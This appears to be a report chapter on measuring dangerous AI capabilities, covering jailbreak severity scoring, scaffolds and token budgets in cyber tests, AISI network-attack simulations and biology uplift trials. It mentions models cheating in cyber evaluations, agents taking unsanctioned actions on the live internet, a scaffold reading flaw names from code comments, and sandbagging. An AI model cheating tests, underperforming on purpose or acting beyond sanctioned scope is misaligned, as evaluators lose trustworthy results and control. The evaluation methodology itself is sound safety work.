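| Ease of weaponization | It takes little effort or skill with AI to turn the technique into an attack | Human–AI team: the work left to the person |
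| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | How many potential attackers could learn it, not a unit of AI |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI. An experienced hacker might understand an answer but not know how to get it from the model. Anthropic also lowers the score for capability gain if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. A tester can partly judge this by grading answers, but finding out how much faster experts work takes a study of people.

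The four scores add up to an initial level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the overall level is zero whatever the other scores. Assessors can raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed one critical flaw in widely used software, since the sum could badly understate the danger.

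The baseline for capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at the time, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero today. By the same reasoning, the finding in the Amazon report would score zero if every rival model could match what Fable 5 did.

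A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because repairing one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all, as with the companies' capability thresholds. The result also depends on who chooses the comparison tools, and a developer has an interest in choosing strong ones.

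The scale covers only failures of safeguards. It can't rate the theft of the weights or the danger of giving the wrong person access to Mythos 5, since that person might get dangerous help without a jailbreak.

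## Measuring a model together with its scaffold

Most of these thresholds and rules rely on tests of a system, and the score depends on the model, the scaffold and how much computing power the tester allows. Two testers can therefore get very different scores from the same model, and a company can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

### How to run the test

A tester should start by fixing the exact version of the model, because one product name can cover several. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

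The tester should also record the version of the scaffold. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) ran automatically generated tests on the scaffolds of AI agents such as SWE-agent and found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. If a bug in the lock app's scaffold cuts off the end of every catalogue page, the model will miss some tools, and its score will rise when somebody fixes the bug.

It helps to use at least two scaffolds. A simple one that works with every model allows fair comparisons, while the strongest one available better shows what a determined user could achieve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used only a simple scaffold in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI with the same prompts and limits, so differences between the scores came from the models or from chance.

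The system then does the task without hints from the tester. Each task has to be repeated because results vary. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times under each set of conditions. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, suggests turning such results into a capability level by sorting tasks by difficulty and finding where the success rate falls to a preset threshold, such as 10%. Setting the threshold in advance prevents the tester from choosing one that gives the verdict they prefer.

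Whether the model gets feedback is easy to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues ran one version of their experiment in which they told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, up to 999 times. In another version, the model could keep submitting answers but was never told whether they were correct. A burglar finds out at once whether a tool fits, so immediate feedback would be realistic in a test of the lock app, but less so for a locksmith who has to order the tool by post.

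Testers should vary one component at a time to find out why a score changed. If a new scaffold comes with ten times the computing budget, they can't tell whether the scaffold or the extra computing improved the score.

Someone should also read the transcripts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating makes a model look stronger than it is, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers also have to contain the system. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts.

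The published score should come with the test conditions, because AISI has noted that small changes in method can greatly change test results. For the lock app, a useful statement would be "40% of 100 difficult locks, with the March version of the model, version 2.1 of the scaffold, catalogue search on, safeguards off, 10 million tokens per attempt, five attempts per lock and no feedback".

### How much computing power to allow

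Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while working on a task. Testers often limit it by capping the number of tokens the model can read and write. A system can use its tokens on one long attempt, which gives it time to find and fix mistakes, or on several shorter attempts, any one of which might succeed. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the tokens across several attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which each action changes the situation.

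AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford.

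Low token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete cyber tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so a low cap makes progress look slower than it is. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, perhaps because the models had no good way to check their own work.

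AISI still uses the cap of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can manage. A low cap is reasonable for that purpose, but the resulting score is a poor guide to the most a model can do.

Irregular has proposed a way to choose a budget:

Cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

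Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce eight, and ten at $60 produce nine. The cost per success falls from $20 to $12.50, then rises to about $67. A criminal who wants to break into as many targets as possible would probably choose the $10 budget. But a government that wants to break into one particular target may pay $60 per attempt to raise its chance of success from 80% to 90%, so an assessor worried about rare, severe attacks should keep testing beyond the budget with the lowest cost per success.

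### How much a scaffold can add

Riegler and colleagues built a program of about 550 lines containing nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code that looked suspicious. They then tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, in two configurations.

In the full pipeline, ordinary software searched the code for suspicious patterns, several copies of the model examined it, and another tool ran the program with unusual inputs to see whether it would crash. The researchers had written some of those inputs by hand. The pipeline found all 9 flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

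The other configuration left out the pattern search, the handwritten inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. The system found 0 of 9 flaws under crash verification, which counts a flaw only if an input written by the model triggers it. It found 2 of 9 when pointing to the right line of code was enough, and it named the type of flaw correctly for only one of those two.

Riegler and colleagues call the stripped-down configuration "autonomous" because it lacks the handcrafted parts. But the full pipeline also worked without human help once started, so it was autonomous too. A report that the system "autonomously found 9 of 9 flaws" would be accurate but badly misleading about the model.

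The handcrafted parts accounted for seven of the nine finds. The one find credited to the model's own reading of the code duplicated something another component had already found. This suggests the pipeline might have done just as well without a model, and running it that way would be a good test.

The study used only one small program, and the researchers revised the scaffold over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. They accept that finding all nine is weak evidence of how the scaffold would perform on other software, but argue that the gap between the configurations is sound because tuning the scaffold could not help the model when it ran without it. This argument is only partly convincing, because tuning raised the top score, so the gap would probably be smaller on a program the researchers had never seen. They also didn't vary the size of the model, and a much larger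 one might have found most of the flaws without the scaffold.

AgentFlow, a project that searches for scaffolds automatically, provides evidence from stronger models. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, pass rates on 89 tasks in a computer terminal ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds using the same model. AgentFlow's own search, using a model with public weights, produced a system that found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten.

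The fourfold range is between the best scaffold and the worst, so swapping one good scaffold for another would usually make much less difference. Some entrants may also have tuned their scaffolds to those 89 tasks. Even so, a test with a single scaffold could make this model look almost anywhere from weak to very capable.

### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

Suppose the lock company tests an old model and a new one on 100 very difficult locks. It tries each model with a plain scaffold and a tuned one, and keeps the token budget the same throughout.

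| | Plain scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| New model | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Gain from the new model | 20 points | 40 points | |

Changing both raises the score from 10% to 80%, a gain of 70 points. If the company changes the model first, the model adds 20 points and the scaffold then adds 50. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 30 and the model then adds 40.

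The two changes add more together than they do separately, and statisticians call the difference an interaction:

Interaction = 80 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 20 points

These 20 points appear only when the company makes both changes. For instance, the tuned scaffold might fetch long technical drawings that only the new model can follow.

One way to divide the 70 points is to average over the two possible orders:

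Model: (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30 points

Scaffold: (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40 points

This splits the interaction equally between the model and the scaffold, which is fair but arbitrary. Nothing in the results shows that half of those 20 points came from the model. The split would also change if the company chose a different plain scaffold or compared the new model with a different old one. The choice of scale matters too. In percentage points, the new model helps more with the tuned scaffold (40 against 20), but as a ratio it helps more with the plain one, where it triples the score instead of doubling it.

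The model therefore has no single share, but most decisions don't need one. If the company is considering publishing the new model's weights, the 80% figure matters most, because other people can build a tuned scaffold too. A customer who already has the tuned scaffold and is deciding whether to pay for the new model should look at the 40-point gain. The average split is useful mainly for describing past progress, and anyone who publishes it should include all four scores.

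### AISI's tests on simulated networks

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of around 20 machines. The system starts with no passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May results come from its later post on the pace of progress.

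| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 | 100 million |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 100 million |

Ten attempts are too few to show small differences reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as large as 3 completions against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. GPT-5.5's change from 2 completions in 10 attempts, when AISI first tested it, to 3 is very weak evidence of improvement.

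Counting only complete attacks also hides a lot of progress. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 got through 16 without ever finishing. The token budget also mattered. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of the simulation The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The simulation was becoming too easy to show differences between the best models, so AISI built harder networks.

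The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken into it in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
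|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The systems formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools when needed. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations. A model that writes its own tools is building part of its scaffold during the test, which makes the line between model and scaffold harder to draw.

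AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capability rather than what a member of the public could do with the product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are good reasons not to expect the same success rate against a real company, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results still support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical for cybersecurity.

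### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI accepts in its framework, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. Riegler and colleagues add that outsiders may have more computing power than the developer, or better ideas about what the model is good at.

The bound applies only to the tasks in the test. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that could succeed in more than 6 of 10 attempts at the simulation might still fail against a well-defended company. The bound also requires that the successes be real. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' software reported a perfect score after reading the names of the flaws from comments in the code, so that score didn't establish a lower bound on capability.

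A company that wants to claim a model is below a threshold needs an upper bound, which is harder to establish. The bound would be more credible if the success rate had stopped rising over a wide range of budgets. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. The tester also has to rule out other causes of a plateau, since McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or time can make a curve look flat when the model could have gone further.

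It would help if several independent teams had tried hard with different scaffolds and got similar results. Easier versions of the task can provide strong evidence too. If the lock model does no better than chance at choosing the right tool from a shortlist of five, it is unlikely to find that tool in a whole catalogue.

The number of attempts limits any such claim, just as the number of participants limits a study of novices. By the same calculation, a system that fails all 10 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%.

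A model might also deliberately perform badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Giving it more attempts won't help, because it could fail all of them on purpose. Under its framework, OpenAI would either use elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or conservatively estimate the highest score the model could have achieved.

Even a careful upper bound needs limits on money and time. Evidence could support the claim that "nobody spending less than $10,000 is likely to exceed 50% in the next six months", but it almost certainly couldn't support "this model can't exceed 50%". Riegler and colleagues criticise relying only on restricting access to models, but they admit that this uncertainty is the best argument for doing so. A company that can't tell what outsiders will manage with its model has a good reason to keep control of it.

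### When to test again

A new scaffold or a larger token budget can take an unchanged model over a threshold. AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every doubling of the budget raises the success rate by the same amount, each one adds about 5.4 percentage points.

Suppose the threshold is 40%. To gain the other 10 points, the model would need just under two doublings of its token budget, to about 180 million tokens. If that costs an attacker an extra $30, the company should treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. If the threshold were 80%, the same calculation would give more than nine doublings, to about 31 billion tokens, so budget alone would be a less urgent worry. The straight-line rule may not hold over such a long range, but it gives the company a rough idea of its safety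 margin.

Falling prices can eliminate that margin even if the model and scaffold stay the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much weaker than Opus 4.6, so these prices don't buy equal ability. But a budget that looks excessive when a company sets its testing limits may be ordinary a year later.

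The company could therefore retest according to how much of the margin a change might use up:

- **A new tool or permission** that lets the system do a step it couldn't do before should trigger a test before release.
- **A higher token limit** should trigger a test if it goes beyond the range the company has already covered. If the earlier test went up to 100 million tokens, raising the product's limit from 5 million to 10 million adds nothing new.
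- **A better scaffold published by somebody else** should trigger a quick test on a small, fixed set of tasks. If the gain uses up half of the margin, the company should repeat the full assessment.
- **A large fall in the price of tokens** should prompt the company to recalculate what an attacker can afford, and to test again if the new budget is outside the range it covered.

A timetable is still useful for catching gradual changes that nobody noticed. Retesting every three months might be sensible for a model within one or two doublings of a threshold, and once a year for one far below it, though these intervals are a matter of judgement. A timetable can't replace the triggers, because a well-funded group could make a result obsolete in a week. AgentFlow's search for better scaffolds took seven days on 192 graphics processors.

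## Measuring people working with models in biology

Most of the companies' biology thresholds depend on what people achieve with a system's help. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without. Two large trials from February 2026 produced results that seem to conflict. In one, novices with AI answered biology questions several times as accurately as novices without it. In the other, novices worked in a real laboratory, and AI made no clear difference to how many finished their tasks.

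### How to build an uplift trial

Suppose the lock company wants to know whether its app helps untrained people open doors. It recruits 200 people, gives half of them the app and the other half a printed catalogue, and counts how many in each group can open a practice door by the end of the day. Every part of this design can affect the result.

Researchers running an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, can't recruit real attackers. They have to decide which of the attackers' characteristics matter and find volunteers who share them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks (standard sets of questions for AI), but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them.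 It warns that a company's own employees are convenient participants but may have more technical skill than many likely attackers.

Researchers should assign the app at random. If people could choose, those who like gadgets might pick it, and they might also be better with locks. Random assignment tends to even out such differences among 200 people, but much less reliably among ten. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring everyone's subject knowledge and skill with AI beforehand, and balancing the groups on both.

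The control group's tools set the baseline, so the app looks less useful if that group has a good catalogue than if it has a bad one. Some people won't realise they can send the app a photograph, and an hour's training could raise their success rate. But if only the app group is trained, it may also learn something about locks, which would inflate the measured uplift. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same training.

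A time limit can make the measured uplift larger or smaller. If the app only makes people faster, it might double the number who succeed within an hour but not change the number who succeed within a month. But a longer trial also gives people time to learn to use the app, which could increase the uplift.

Biologists use harmless proxy tasks because testing people on the real task could be dangerous. A proxy usually leaves out part of the real task, such as obtaining materials. The trial will overstate how much AI adds in real life if people usually fail at the missing part and AI doesn't help with it, and will understate it if AI helps most with that part.

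The people who score the results shouldn't know who had AI, because they might judge one group more generously. Researchers should also publish their choice of main outcome and their analysis plan in advance (pre-registration). Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report only the best one. If AI had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test for significance (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

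### Novices answering questions on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the control condition could search the web but not use AI, while those in the other condition could consult several leading models and compare their answers.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect of roughly three and a half times. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares successes divided by failures in the two groups.

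Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On questions about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, compared with 31% for experts. This lead is less impressive than it first sounds, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25% and models alone scored 49%, so synergy was −24 percentage points. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, assisted novices scored 42% and models alone scored 61%. These novices failed to draw out or accept much of what the models could offer.

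One likely reason is that they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Participants with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, was an exception. Assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, the trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, and a few participants found questions posted in full online, so this is weak evidence of positive synergy.

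The longest task, a virology design exercise, showed no uplift. People scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed most of what AI could have added. If so, including a single document in the baseline was enough to eliminate a large uplift. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

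The trial's biggest weakness is that only ten people did six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with and without AI by a fixed rule, not at random. Comparing each person with themselves removes many differences in ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general. The other 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and design tasks, with AI access assigned at random.

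### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people through 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

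The participants attempted five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that couldn't produce a dangerous one. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The pre-registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

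| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Chance of a gap this favourable to AI if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 76% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 6% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 2.5% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The same counts give a difference between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better with AI. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift unlikely but provides little evidence about a modest one.

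The secondary results mostly favoured AI. More people with AI succeeded at four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The gap was larger among the 128 people who attended regularly, but leaving out the others can undo some of the balance that random assignment created.

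Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a pre-registered result. Still, both analyses suggest that AI helped people get further, even if it didn't help more of them finish.

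As in the computer trial, many people got less from the models than they might have. About 40% of the AI group never sent the models a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells, but that could be because people who were struggling asked more questions.

A much smaller laboratory study found a difference in the same direction as the secondary results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would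 still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the study. In early sessions, an AI that could use video and speech often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model mostly avoided this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials should concentrate on recording such details, because people and settings vary too much for formal statistical tests to make sense. Their approach is a good way to learn where AI helps, but a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs to know how much the model helps.

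### Trials in the companies' model reports

Companies usually have to make that decision within weeks, so they run smaller trials. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a plan for producing a difficult virus. The method was already published, and nobody did any laboratory work. Graders counted how many of 18 critical errors each plan contained. Any one of these errors would make the whole procedure fail.

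| Group | Number of people or runs | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. They didn't come close to Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, an average below 1.8 errors. The model alone did about as well as the people using it, which suggests that even trained biologists added little to the model's performance on this written task.

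A change in conditions can easily confuse a comparison, as with the two older models. The group using Opus 4.6, the newer of the two, made more errors than the group using Opus 4.5, but it had three days instead of four days to use its 16 hours. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. The trial had no separate control group, so it measured the quality of the assisted plans but not how much the model had improved them.

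By September 2026, Anthropic was using a different design for Mythos 5.1. It paired each of five biologists with an expert in using AI and asked the teams to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. This is some evidence that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but every team had the AI, so the study doesn't show how well the biologists would have done without it.

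Outside testing of OpenAI's models has also used other methods. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing the model with knowledge questions and multi-step agent tasks, and having experts assess a version with its guardrails removed. These tests can find dangerous abilities quickly, but they don't measure how many more novices would succeed with the model's help.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

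The two February trials used models of roughly the same generation, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, so progress in AI can't explain most of the gap between their results. That progress does matter when comparing either trial with the Los Alamos study, which used an older model, or with anything released since.

The models' mistakes held people back, as did the more obvious problem, people's lack of practice at physical laboratory work. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, even though that depends heavily on careful handling. People found assembling DNA much harder. They had to choose the right DNA fragments and supplies, and the models' answers were often wrong. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

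The outcomes were also very different. A participant in the computer trial could get credit for one correct answer, whereas the main laboratory outcome required success at three long tasks. If AI improved only one of them, the overall gain would be small. For example, if the 1.25-fold gain in growing cells were real and carried through to the end, it would raise completion of all three tasks from 6.6% to only about 8.2%.

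Users also had to do more with the AI in the laboratory. A benchmark question already contains the details an expert thought important, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to notice what is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In its September report, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes. Everyone in the laboratory trial took a four-hour course in using AI, but a course that short probably can't teach people how to challenge a model.

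Finally, the laboratory trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Its researchers planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A standard estimate of the number of people needed in each group, for a 90% chance of detecting an increase with a one-sided 5% test, is:

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. At the planned rates, each group needs about 72 people, close to the number recruited. But detecting an increase from 5% to 10% would take about 470 people per group. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

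This makes it hard to choose a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that very few people can do without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. But if the task is so hard that almost everyone in both groups fails, as in the laboratory trial, researchers can't tell a useless AI from a fairly helpful one. Scoring intermediate steps helps, as long as the researchers choose them in advance.

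### How the measure changes the verdict

The choice between a difference and a ratio can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The table applies the computer trial's odds ratio of 4.16 to tasks of different difficulty. The rates with AI come from this formula, where p is the rate without it:

rate with AI = 4.16p ÷ (1 − p + 4.16p)

| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
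| 1% | 4.0% | 3.0 points | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18.0% | 13.0 points | 3.6 |
| 30% | 64.1% | 34.1 points | 2.1 |
| 60% | 86.2% | 26.2 points | 1.4 |
| 90% | 97.4% | 7.4 points | 1.1 |

The odds ratio is the same in every row. If a company's threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the AI crosses it on the three hardest tasks, but if the threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points, the AI crosses it only on the tasks with baselines of 30% and 60%.

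The real trials show the same problem. AI raised accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points in the computer trial, and the laboratory trial recorded a gain of 13.5 points for growing cells. The gains are nearly equal, but the ratios are about 3.5 and 1.25. Reporting only the ratios would make the two results look much further apart than reporting only the percentage points.

Average errors can also fall without more people succeeding. People with Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors than people with Opus 4.6, but one critical error is enough to make a plan fail, and none of the 12 people with Mythos Preview produced a complete plan. The improvement may be an early warning, because a few more gains of that size could produce working plans. It hasn't yet raised the success rate, although with only 12 participants the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

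Researchers should therefore publish the success rate in each group, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. The difference between the rates is usually more useful for estimating harm because it gives the number of extra successes per attempt. But nobody should apply a difference measured on an easy proxy to a much harder real task. Adding 13 percentage points to a task at which one novice in a thousand succeeds would almost certainly exaggerate the danger.

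### Control groups, motivation and safeguards

Medical researchers can usually keep a new drug away from the control group, but anyone with a phone can use AI. If some of the control group use it secretly, and some of the AI group ignore it, the measured uplift shrinks:

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − c − d)

Here c is the share of the control group that uses AI, d is the share of the AI group that doesn't, and the formula assumes that everyone who uses AI benefits equally. Suppose the lock app's true uplift is 25 percentage points. If 20% of the control group borrow the app and 10% of the app group never open it, the measured uplift will be only 17.5 points.

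The laboratory trial blocked AI on the control group's devices and network, but four of the group's 76 members admitted using AI occasionally to study. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. In the computer trial, the researchers recorded every use of AI on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. In a laboratory, one person's mistake can also contaminate shared equipment and spoil someone else's work.

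The guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, regardless of what they used. This preserves the benefits of random assignment and measures the effect of having access to AI. But a determined attacker would use a useful tool, so researchers studying misuse should also estimate the effect on people who used the AI properly.

Pay affects both effort and honesty. Most participants doing the written tasks in the computer trial earned an hourly wage without bonuses for good results. That gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to keep going when a question became tedious. McCaslin and colleagues note that threat models often involve highly motivated people, and recommend good hourly pay with bonuses for milestones. Bonuses make cheating more tempting, so studies that offer them need better monitoring.

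The laboratory trial ran with the safety classifiers off, and Anthropic's trials used versions of its models trained without the usual refusals. Both choices suit a test of capability. Participants in the computer trial used models that still had safeguards, so its results reflect both the models' ability and the strength of those safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The finding is worrying, but the conclusion goes too far, because people may not have mentioned refusals and many of the questions may not have been dangerous enough to trigger one. A trial could test the safeguards directly by comparing three groups: one without AI, one with the ordinary product, and one with the same product with its safeguards off. The difference between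 the last two groups would show how much uplift the safeguards prevent.

### How long a result stays useful

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and the researchers gave the AI group access to them as they appeared. This is realistic, because attackers can switch models too, but it means the result doesn't measure the effect of any single model. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, which ran the trial, the researchers call what they measured a "snapshot".

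A finding that AI didn't help people goes out of date much faster than a finding that it did. If a 2025 model clearly helped novices, a stronger model with a similar interface probably will too. But if a model didn't help, the next one may fix the mistakes that held people back. By December 2026, the laboratory trial was still good evidence about the obstacles novices face, but weak evidence that current models can't help people overcome them.

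Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the capability frontier because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable for any one model, but small improvements add up. A company should therefore set a limit in advance and run a new trial once the total gain on cheaper tests since the last trial exceeds it.

### Using the standards as a checklist

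The guidelines contain 33 items and, by their own account, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They are still useful for finding gaps, as is the advice from McCaslin and colleagues. Here are some of the main items, applied to the large laboratory trial and to Anthropic's trial of written plans.

| What to check | Laboratory trial | Anthropic's trial of written plans |
|---|---|---|
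| Who took part | Novices, mostly undergraduates | Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background |
| Size of groups | 77 and 76 | 12, 10 and 6, plus an earlier trial |
| How people joined a group | Random, run by an independent statistician | Not stated |
| Training in AI | Four hours for everyone | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Removed for Mythos Preview |
| Whether scorers knew who had AI | They didn't | Not stated |
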